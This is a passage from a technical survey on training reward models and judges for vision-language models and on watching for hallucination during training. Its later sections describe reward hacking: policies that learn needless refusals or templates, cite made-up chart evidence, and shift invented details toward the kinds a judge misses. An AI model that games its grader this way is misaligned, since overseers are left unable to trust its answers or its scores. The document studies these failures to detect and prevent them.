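2. For each pair, the method compares the loss of the copy with images, $\mathcal{L}_i$, with the loss of the text-only copy, $\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{text}}$, and calculates a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_i + \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{text}}}$$

3. The copy with images learns from $w_i \mathcal{L}_i$ instead of $\mathcal{L}_i$. The weight acts as a fixed number at each step, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating it.
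4. After training, the developer discards the text-only copy, so grading costs no more than before.

Suppose the copy with images has a gap of 1 on each of two pairs. On the first, the text-only copy has a gap of 3, so the weight is 0.13. On the second, the wording is misleading and the text-only copy has a gap of −1, so the weight is 0.81, six times that of the first pair.

With this method, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on a model's own dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models gained less, with increases of 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six combinations, which is partly expected because the training favors pairs that a text-only model gets wrong. The higher accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of a real improvement.

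Li and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers by InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on three benchmarks:

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
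| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the ordinary RLHF-V model picked worse answers than InternVL2-8B gave without any selection. The ordinary POVID model did the same on LLaVA-Bench, which tests helpfulness. Reweighting improved every result, although some gains were small. GPT-4o's bias toward informative answers may also have affected the grades.

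### Wrong labels look like hard pairs

A text-only model can fail on a pair because the right choice depends on the image or because the label is wrong. The weight $w$ can't fully separate these cases. The next table compares three invented pairs. Its last two columns show each pair's gradient weight, or how strongly it affects the model's update, before and after multiplying by $w$.

| Pair | Text-only gap | Gap with image | $w$ | Pull, ordinary | Pull, reweighted |
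|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is enough | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| The image decides | −1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| The label is wrong | −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The formula partly protects against wrong labels because it gives the most weight to pairs that the text-only copy gets wrong and the copy with images gets right. The mislabeled pair has 2.7 times as much influence on training as the useful pair without reweighting, and 1.7 times as much with it. Compared with the pair that can be decided from the text alone, however, its influence rises from 2.7 times to 10 times as much. Early in training, when the copy with images can't yet distinguish the two answers, the formula gives a mislabeled pair and a useful pair the same weight.

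Zhang, Zhao and colleagues treat the same kind of pair in nearly the opposite way. They score each pair from public datasets with several reward models. Among the pairs where the models disagree with the label overall, they flip the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. Another reward model then checks the result. If it still disagrees, several vision-language models vote on the pair with the answers in both orders, and they remove the pair if the vote is tied.

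This cleaning seems to matter. Adding 472,000 uncleaned pairs to their own 470,000 lowered accuracy across the three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding a cleaned version raised it to 80.5%. But if the reward models share a text-only shortcut, their rankings will also conflict with correct labels when the image contradicts the wording. The method would then flip the labels on some of the pairs that Li and colleagues want to emphasize. Only someone who looks at the image can reliably tell these pairs from mislabeled ones.

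Reweighting also needs enough pairs in which the wording is misleading. The text-only model was right on 99.5% of POVID's test pairs. If the rate is the same in the training data, the wording is misleading in only about 80 of the 16,336 pairs, too few to teach the reward model much about images.

### Does text-only preference data help?

Several teams have found that adding preference pairs without images helps, which is surprising if shortcuts in the text are the problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained separate reward models on various datasets, and tested them with images. The table shows accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which covers areas such as knowledge, mathematics and safety, and on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench.

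| Training data | Type | Multimodal RewardBench | Hallucination pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | With images | 65.3 | 92.4 |
| MMPR | With images | 69.8 | 95.5 |
| R1-Reward | With images | 61.7 or 67.9 | 78.4 |
| Olmo-2 | Text only | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| Tulu-3 | Text only | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| Ultra-Hard | Text only | 68.5 | 62.6 |

Models trained on the text-only datasets did about as well as the others on the broad benchmark, but at least 15 points worse on hallucinations. Training pairs without images can teach a model to recognize sound reasoning or a safe refusal, since both are visible in the text, but not to check a claim against a picture. The model does keep whatever visual ability it had before.

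Some of these figures are unreliable. The paper gives two different results for R1-Reward on the broad benchmark. It also lists Tulu-3's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench as 55.1%, which is impossible because the model scored above 60% in all three categories. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in the final BaseReward model's results and could not reproduce those results. The hallucination scores may also be inflated, because *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with the RLAIF-V training set.

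Two other studies trained reward models first on text-only pairs, then on pairs with captions, and finally on pairs with images. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) found that after the first two stages, 5,000 pairs with images worked about as well as 83,000 without those stages. When the reward model selected the best of eight answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B, 40.6% of the selected answers on MMHal-Bench contained hallucinations, compared with 47.9% for an ordinary reward model. Training without any images gave worse results, especially in reinforcement learning. Using 20,000 selected text-only pairs worked better than using 40,000.

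In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes its reasoning before choosing an answer, using 400,000 text-only pairs, 20,000 with captions and 20,000 with images. They compared it with a model trained only on the multimodal pairs. Average accuracy across the three categories of VL-RewardBench was 75.9% for the first model and 66.6% for the second. The gain was 18.2 points on general questions, 6.0 on reasoning and 3.7 on hallucinations. Hallucinations make up 749 of the 1,247 pairs, so the overall gain is about 6 points, rather than 9, when the categories are weighted by their number of pairs.

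These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a text part is useful across datasets when it reflects sound reasoning but not when it reflects how a particular dataset was made. Any large text part still leaves less for the model to learn from the image. A developer who adds text-only pairs should therefore check hallucination pairs separately and repeat the image ablation, since an improved average could hide weaker use of the image.

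### Auditing a preference dataset

A developer can look for shortcuts before paying for the full training run:

1. **Record where the answers came from.** For each pair, the developer notes which model or person wrote each answer and whether anyone edited it. A source that appears mostly on one side is a likely shortcut. This is also the time to remove images and pairs that overlap with the planned benchmarks.
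2. **Test simple features.** The developer measures how well length, formatting, hedging and refusals predict the preferred answer. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search. In the safety part of a text-only benchmark, it found that apologetic refusals were a nearly perfect sign of the preferred answer.
3. **Train a text-only reward model.** The developer divides the data into five parts with no shared images, trains on four and scores the fifth, then rotates until every pair has a score. A model with images provides the comparison.
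4. **Test the text-only model on another dataset.** If its accuracy falls to near 50%, it has mostly learned shortcuts. If it stays high, some of what it learned may be real differences in quality.
5. **Check the failures against the images.** People examine a random sample of the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong and sort them into wrong labels, pairs that the image decides, and matters of taste.

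Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs and the text-only model gets 85,000 right. The developer has people check 200 of the 15,000 failures, and they find 60 wrong labels and 90 pairs that can't be judged without the image. This suggests that the failures include roughly 4,500 wrong labels, give or take about 1,000, and about 6,750 pairs that can teach the reward model to use the image. Reweighting is worth trying, but only after correcting as many of the wrong labels as possible. The other 85,000 pairs need a smaller check too, since a wrong label can match the answer that a text shortcut favors.

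If the sample contains few pairs that can only be judged by looking at the image, the developer needs new data. One option is to add pairs in which the answer with the feature the model favors is the worse one, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did for text-only reward models that strongly favored structured answers. This works for shortcuts the developer has already identified.

A more general option is to use the same two answers with two different images, so that each answer is better for one of them. The text part then helps on one pair as much as it hurts on the other. If the image part is equally large in both, the gaps are $T + V$ and $-T + V$. The combined loss is lowest when $T = 0$, so the model can improve only through the image. Goyal and colleagues used the same principle to balance VQA questions. Such pairs take a lot of work to make because someone has to find or edit a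 suitable second image, but adding a few thousand to a larger dataset might be enough, given how little image data the model in *RoVRM* needed. A developer could test this by adding the pairs in stages and measuring accuracy on other datasets after each stage.

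## Using the grades for training and watching for hallucination

Even a judge that passes most of the earlier tests makes some mistakes. Whether a policy learns to exploit them depends on how much an invented detail can raise or lower the policy's reward.

### When an invented detail pays

In an example with invented numbers, a policy describes photographs, and each extra detail raises its grade by 0.3 points before deductions. The extra details are false 40% of the time, and the judge deducts 2 points for each false one it catches. If the judge catches a quarter of the false details, the average deduction per extra detail is 0.4 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.2 points. The policy still gains 0.1 points per detail, so it learns to add more. If the judge catches half, the average deduction is 0.4 points, and each extra detail lowers the grade by an average of 0.1 points.

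In general, an extra detail pays when

$$b > p\,c\,k$$

where $b$ is the bonus for the detail, $p$ is the chance that it is false, $c$ is the share of false details that the judge catches, and $k$ is the penalty. With the numbers above, the break-even catch rate is 37.5%.

The judges that Cai and colleagues tested rejected 42% of wrong answers given without an explanation and about 30% of those given with a plausible one. These rates are for whole answers, but if the rates for single details were similar, adding a plausible explanation would be enough to make inventing a detail raise the average reward in this example.

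An average catch rate above the break-even point is not enough, because the policy can learn which errors the judge misses. Suppose the judge catches 70% of wrong colors but only 10% of invented words on signs. If the policy makes both errors equally often, the judge catches 40% overall, which is slightly above break-even. But a detail about a sign lowers the score by only 0.08 points on average, so the policy learns to write less about colors and more about signs.

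A stricter judge can cause the opposite problem. If it catches half the false details but also flags 10% of the true ones, each detail loses a further 0.6 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.12 points on average. The policy then learns to leave out things it can see clearly.

The size of the bonus can matter little, because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within each group. Suppose the policy writes five correct answers that earn equal rewards, except that two get an extra 0.3 points for detail. Those two have advantages of about 1.2 and the other three have about −0.8, so the update depends entirely on the detail bonus. A bonus of 3 points would give the same advantages.

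### Training directly on preference pairs

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. DPO compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the policy has become to write it:

$$R(Q, I, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid Q, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid Q, I)}$$

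$\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model write answer $y$, and $\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to the reference model. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley-Terry loss that developers use for reward models. At the start, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy becomes twice as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the gap between the scores is 0.14 with $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss falls to 0.63.

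The judge grades the pairs before training starts, so nothing in the process penalizes new kinds of invention that appear later.

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much DPO learns from the images. Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, was trained on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the 96-question hallucination test, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. The policy could learn the preferences without the images, like the reward models that learned text-only shortcuts.

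The images added little to what the policy learned from these pairs, but this does not show that it ignored images when it answered the test questions. It may have learned habits that help with any image, such as making fewer uncertain claims.

### Contrasting two images

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. The policy should find the preferred answer more likely with the original image $I$ than with a less informative one, $I^-$:

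$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(Q, I, y^c) - R(Q, I^-, y^c)\big)$$

The less informative image is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The method also adds a term to help keep the preferred answer's score from falling below 0. Without it, DPO can make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

The table shows the results for two models. Object HalBench measures how many descriptions mention an object that is not in the image. Coverage, from the AMBER benchmark, is the share of objects in an image that the model mentions.

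| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations | Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

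Ordinary DPO raised LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 8 points, or about eight questions, but lowered it on Object HalBench. With mDPO, both LLaVA and Bunny hallucinated less on both tests. Bunny's answers also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the images, so some of its improvement may have come from its answers describing less.

The image comparison contributed more than the term that protects the preferred answer. Bunny scored 2.36 on MMHal-Bench without the image comparison and 2.50 without the other term. When Wang and colleagues used a random image instead of a crop as the second image, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.7%, probably because an unrelated image is too easy to tell apart from the original.

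However, the method does not correct the labels. If the preferred answer contains an invented detail, the image comparison still makes that answer more likely with the original image. The comparison trains the policy to depend on the image, which helps only if the preferred answer describes the image correctly.

### Two kinds of insensitivity

In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain what goes wrong more exactly by splitting the policy's preference between two answers into a part that comes from the text and a part that the image adds, much as a reward model's gap is split into $T$ and $V$. The text part is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities when the policy has no image.

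Across-image insensitivity means that hiding the important part of the image barely changes the preference for the better answer over the worse one. Within-image insensitivity means that even the complete image does little to favor the better answer.

The first problem can lead to the second. Suppose the image with its important part hidden changes each answer's log-probability by at most 0.05, compared with no image. This can shift the preference toward the better answer by at most 0.10. If restoring the hidden part adds at most another 0.10, the complete image shifts the preference by at most 0.20, which is too little to overcome a language prior that favors the worse answer by 1.0.

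PEA-DPO also compares two images, but chooses the second more carefully. The researchers made 30 copies of each training image, hiding a different random 9% in each. They then used CLIP, a model that represents the content of images as numbers, to pick the copy least similar to the original. Because every copy hides the same amount of the image, the chosen one is more likely to lack something important.

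Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with this method on 22,000 preference pairs lowered its hallucination rate from 54% to 36% on MMHal-Bench and from 53.6% to 4.3% on Object HalBench. When the second image was completely black, the rate on MMHal-Bench was 41%. Training on only the answer comparison or only the image comparison also improved the model's MMHal-Bench score, but combining the two worked best.

Coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the model became somewhat more cautious. To check that it was not just writing less, they measured what share of the objects in the Object HalBench images it mentioned. The share was 52.3%, close to the 54.5% for a competing method that hallucinated more than twice as often. They did not report the share for the original model, so readers cannot tell how much it fell with training. They tested only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter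 versions of LLaVA-1.5, an old model by 2026.

### Where the labels came from

The pairs in the mDPO experiment came from an early version of VLFeedback, whose labels reward models can largely predict without the images. For the full dataset, described in *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 82,400 instructions and had at least four models from a pool of 12 respond to each. GPT-4V rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. In each of the resulting 399,400 pairs, the preferred response is the one with the higher average rating.

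Averaging the ratings lets a more helpful answer win even if it is less faithful to the image. Suppose GPT-4V gives one answer 3 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and gives another 5, 4 and 5. The second wins by 4.67 to 4.33 despite its lower faithfulness rating. A developer can avoid this by requiring the preferred answer to be rated at least as faithful as the rejected one.

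The faithfulness ratings may not be independent either. They had nearly the same distribution as the helpfulness ratings, and Li and colleagues suggest that how helpful a response seemed influenced GPT-4V's judgment of its faithfulness. The similar distributions are only weak evidence of this, since better models may write responses that are both more helpful and more accurate.

They also warn that GPT-4V may favor long but inaccurate responses, though they did not measure how strongly. On 200 pairs, it agreed with people 76% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. This agreement makes random mistakes less of a concern, but people and GPT-4V could both prefer detailed responses.

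An earlier paper, *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), trained the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on these labels using DPO and compared it with two versions trained on much simpler labels. One set of labels always preferred the longest answer, and the other always preferred GPT-4V's answer.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.89 |
| Longest answer preferred | 2.59 |
| GPT-4V's answer preferred | 2.81 |
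| GPT-4V's ratings | 3.02 |

A judge that prefers the longest answer is an extreme case of text dominance, and training on its labels made the policy worse at a hallucination test. Training on GPT-4V's ratings improved the policy, so those ratings must contain useful information beyond length and authorship. The policy trained on them also wrote longer answers, averaging 27.3 words instead of 22.3, so longer answers alone are not a sign of harm.

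Li and colleagues interpret the poor result for the longest answers as a sign that exploiting length may not be common in vision-language models. The experiment does not support this, because it shows only that training on a preference for length lowers the score on a test that does not reward length. A policy could still get higher grades by writing longer answers if the judge favors them.

### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

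In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training, so it has many more chances to find what the judge misses. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. Most of its tests used image questions that a model should either answer or refuse for safety reasons.

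They compared three rewards:

- **Outcome only.** The reward depends mainly on whether the policy answers or refuses. A correct refusal of a risky question earns 3 points, while an answer to a harmless one earns 1.5.
- **Reference answer.** The policy also earns up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer.
- **Keyword evidence.** The policy earns a further bonus for words on a list of things in the image, and loses points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

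After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified each response as reward hacking or not. The table shows the share classified as reward hacking on 320 questions with clear labels.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Keyword evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

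Larger models exploited the rewards less, but even at 32 billion parameters, the outcome-only reward made 54.9% of responses worse than before reinforcement learning. With the reference answer, responses improved slightly on average, but 26.4% still got worse. On a set that included ambiguous questions, the smallest model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward rose to 48.1%.

These percentages mostly exclude invented details, because the grader's instructions define hacking as needless refusals, short templates, and generic or overly cautious responses. All three rewards also deduct 0.01 points per word, which discourages long answers. The results show that a policy will exploit a flawed reward, but they don't measure how often it would hallucinate if the judge scored detailed answers higher.

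In one example from the study, the policy answers a question about a chart correctly but gives made-up evidence from the chart, and still gets a high reward. Checking only the final answer would not reveal the problem. Yao and colleagues do not report how common this was.

They also propose a measure called the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate. It is the hacking rate among responses that earned a higher reward than the same model's response before reinforcement learning:

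$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big)$$

In several runs, this rate was higher than the hacking rate for all responses, so the gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because the earlier responses may also have been cases of hacking. The responses that got worse are more direct evidence.

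### Why a keyword check can backfire

The keyword check was meant to make the policy use the image, but the hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with the check at all four model sizes. A difference of 2.2 points is only about seven questions. Chance is a less likely explanation because the rate was higher at every size, but the models answered the same questions, so the four results aren't independent.

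A policy could exploit the check by naming listed items without describing them correctly. If an image shows a dog under a bench, and "dog" and "bench" are both on the list, "The dog is on the bench" earns the same credit as the correct description. A policy that names a quarter of the listed items earns 0.375 points whatever it says about them. It can also lose points for a true detail that the list omits, as with an incomplete caption.

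For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge that decided whether the main claims matched the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual checks help only when reliable. This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the task and the check, so it cannot show how much the better check contributed.

The final grader was also a vision-language judge, and for the chart questions it was the same model that had supplied the reward. A policy that learned to exploit this judge's weaknesses would therefore also score higher in the final results. Using a different judge, or having people check a sample, would make the comparison more convincing.

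### Paying the policy to watch

Another approach is to penalize answers that do not depend on the visual input. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, did this while training Qwen3-VL-8B to answer five-option multiple-choice questions about videos. Xu counted an answer as a shortcut if it stayed the same when the frames were shuffled.

The basic reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. Xu subtracted a penalty, $\lambda$, when a correct answer did not change with the shuffled video. The table shows results from late in training, on questions unlike those used for training. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

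| Penalty $\lambda$ | Unchanged answers | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

Without a penalty, the share of unchanged answers rose from about 75–78% to 91%, mostly between steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed behaved almost identically. With a penalty of 1, the share first rose to about 89% and then fell to 67%, so a policy can partly unlearn the shortcut.

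Raising the penalty from 0 to 2 cut the share of correct, unchanged answers by 40 points but raised the share of correct answers that depended on frame order by only 13, so overall accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu nevertheless suggests that the drop mostly removed correct answers that the model had reached without using the video.

The reward may explain much of this. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that does not change earns 0 points and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1, so the policy scores higher by being wrong. Some questions, such as what color a car is, have the same answer in any order, and a model that watched carefully would lose points on them. A fairer penalty would apply only to questions whose answer should change with the order.

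The timing of the penalty seemed to matter. Xu took the unpenalized policy at three stages of training and trained each version for 50 more steps with a penalty of 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the sharp rise, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it began well after. Starting early doesn't guarantee a low share, because the run with the same penalty from the first step still reached 89% before improving. All of these results come from one model.

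### Testing the policy's own description

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, reward the policy for writing a useful description of the image. Training on each question has two stages:

1. The policy receives the image and the question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It earns a reward if the answer is correct.
2. The same model receives only the question and its own description, and answers again. It earns a second reward if this answer is also correct.

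The second reward should encourage descriptions that contain everything the answer needs. The method calculates a separate advantage for each reward. It needs no outside judge, but it does need questions with known answers. In one comparison, training took 13 hours with this method and 10.5 hours with the ordinary one.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 52.2% across seven benchmarks with both rewards and 50.7% with the answer reward alone. On HallusionBench, it scored 68.9% and 66.6%.

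The second reward checks whether a description leads to the right answer, not whether the description is true. For example, a policy asked what color a banana is can guess yellow without using the image and write "a ripe yellow banana on a wooden table". If the banana is yellow, the policy earns both rewards, even if there is no table.

Li and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly after a description that was not enough for Gemini-2.5-Flash to reach the same answer. They report that adding the second reward lowered this rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, the published results for the seven benchmarks average about 8.7% both with and without that reward. These results therefore don't show that the reward reduced shortcuts in this model, although its accuracy improved.

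### Penalizing only the unsupported words

A low grade for a whole answer gives the policy no information about which words caused it. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called PERCEVAL to find those words. PERCEVAL compares each claim in an answer with the image and lists the exact phrases that are wrong.

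Ordinary GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, $\hat{A}_i$. With PERCEVAL, the advantage of word $t$ becomes

$$\hat{A}'_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |\hat{A}_i|$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a word in a listed phrase and 0 for any other word, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the recommended $\alpha$ of 0.1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.9 for an unsupported word, and an advantage of −1 becomes −1.1.

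A false detail in an otherwise successful answer therefore still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, though by less than the rest of the answer. Because $\alpha$ never exceeds 1, the penalty can at most cancel this effect.

The method still improved most of the results. On V*, which tests finding small objects in 191 detailed images, a 3-billion-parameter policy scored 83.3%, up from 80.1% with ordinary GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 86.4%, up from 84.3%. These gains are about six and four more correct answers, respectively. The larger policy got slightly worse at reading charts.

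Strengthening the penalty to $\alpha = 0.3$ reduced the smaller policy's accuracy on V* to 78.5%, lower than with ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues suggest that the penalty also applied to harmless words inside the listed phrases.

They also tracked the share of answers PERCEVAL flagged during training. It fell at first and then leveled off, which they take as evidence that the policy was not exploiting PERCEVAL, since exploitation would have kept the share falling. But the share could also level off once the policy has replaced the errors PERCEVAL catches with errors it misses. Distinguishing these explanations would require a separate check of the answers, and the tests they report measure accuracy rather than hallucination.

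### How much of the harm is measured

The experiment with the longest answers is direct evidence that a crude text-based preference can worsen a policy's results on a hallucination test. Conversely, Sun and colleagues' policy did better on the same test when the reward model had captions to check answers against, though their new reward model also differed in other ways.

Neither experiment measured a judge's informativeness bias and then counted the invented details in the answers of a policy trained on its verdicts. Yao and colleagues measured mostly refusals and templates, and Xu measured answers that did not depend on the order of the frames. The claim that biases found in judges will produce hallucinations in policies is therefore a reasonable inference, and the size of the effect is unknown. Developers have to measure it in the policy itself, because a judge's test results may predict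 it poorly, just as grounding scores failed to predict which judges would select the right answers.

### What to log during training

The developer needs a fixed set of images and questions outside the training data. The policy answers them at regular intervals, and people or an independent judge check the answers. This judge should come from a different model family than the judge that supplies the reward, and people should check some of its verdicts.

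| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Reward and independent grade | The reward rises while the independent grade falls |
| False visual claims per answer and per 100 claims | Either number rises |
| Share of important visible details mentioned | It falls while the hallucination rate improves |
| Answer length, refusals and repeated phrases | A sudden change, especially across unrelated questions |
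| Answers with the correct image and a similar wrong one | More answers stay the same when they should change |
| Share of false claims that the training judge catches | It falls as training continues |

The developer needs to measure both the number of false claims per answer and the share of claims that are false. Suppose an answer originally makes 5 claims about an image, 0.5 of them false on average. If the policy learns to make only 2 claims, 0.2 of them false, the number of false claims per answer falls by 60% because the answers are shorter, but 10% of claims are still false.

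The last row matters because the judge's original test results go out of date. In the first example in this section, inventing details lowers the policy's average reward when the judge catches half of the false ones. If the policy stops making the errors the judge catches, the remaining errors are harder to catch. Once the catch rate falls below 37.5%, inventing details raises the average reward again, even though the judge has not changed. People therefore need to find the false claims in recent answers and check how many the judge caught.

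Checks should be frequent early in training. The shortcut in Xu's experiment appeared within about eight steps, so a developer who checked only every 100 steps would have missed its start. Automatic checks can run every few steps, with human checks at longer intervals and whenever the logs change suddenly. Each check also needs a large enough sample. If the share of answers with a false claim rises from 10% to 15%, 400 answers per check are just enough to distinguish the rise from chance.

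### When to stop

One bad result may be a fluke, so the developer can repeat the check on new questions. Training should stop if false claims have risen again while the reward is still increasing, if the judge's catch rate has fallen below the break-even point, or if the policy has started giving the same refusal or template to unrelated questions.

A stricter version of the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate counts only false claims that the original policy's answer to the same question did not make. This can show whether the reward is causing the false claims. Suppose the reward rose on 250 of 400 questions, and 50 of those answers (20%) contain a new false claim, compared with 12 of the other 150 (8%). New false claims are then more common where the reward rose, and more training on the same reward would probably make the problem worse.

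The developer can then return to the last version saved before the rise and examine the false claims that the judge missed. If most involve one kind of detail, such as text on signs, the judge needs better training or a closer view of that part of the image. Simply increasing the penalty is risky, since stronger penalties lowered accuracy in both the PERCEVAL and the shuffled-video experiments. Before training resumes, the repaired judge should grade the answers that exposed the problem and new ones that were not used to repair it.
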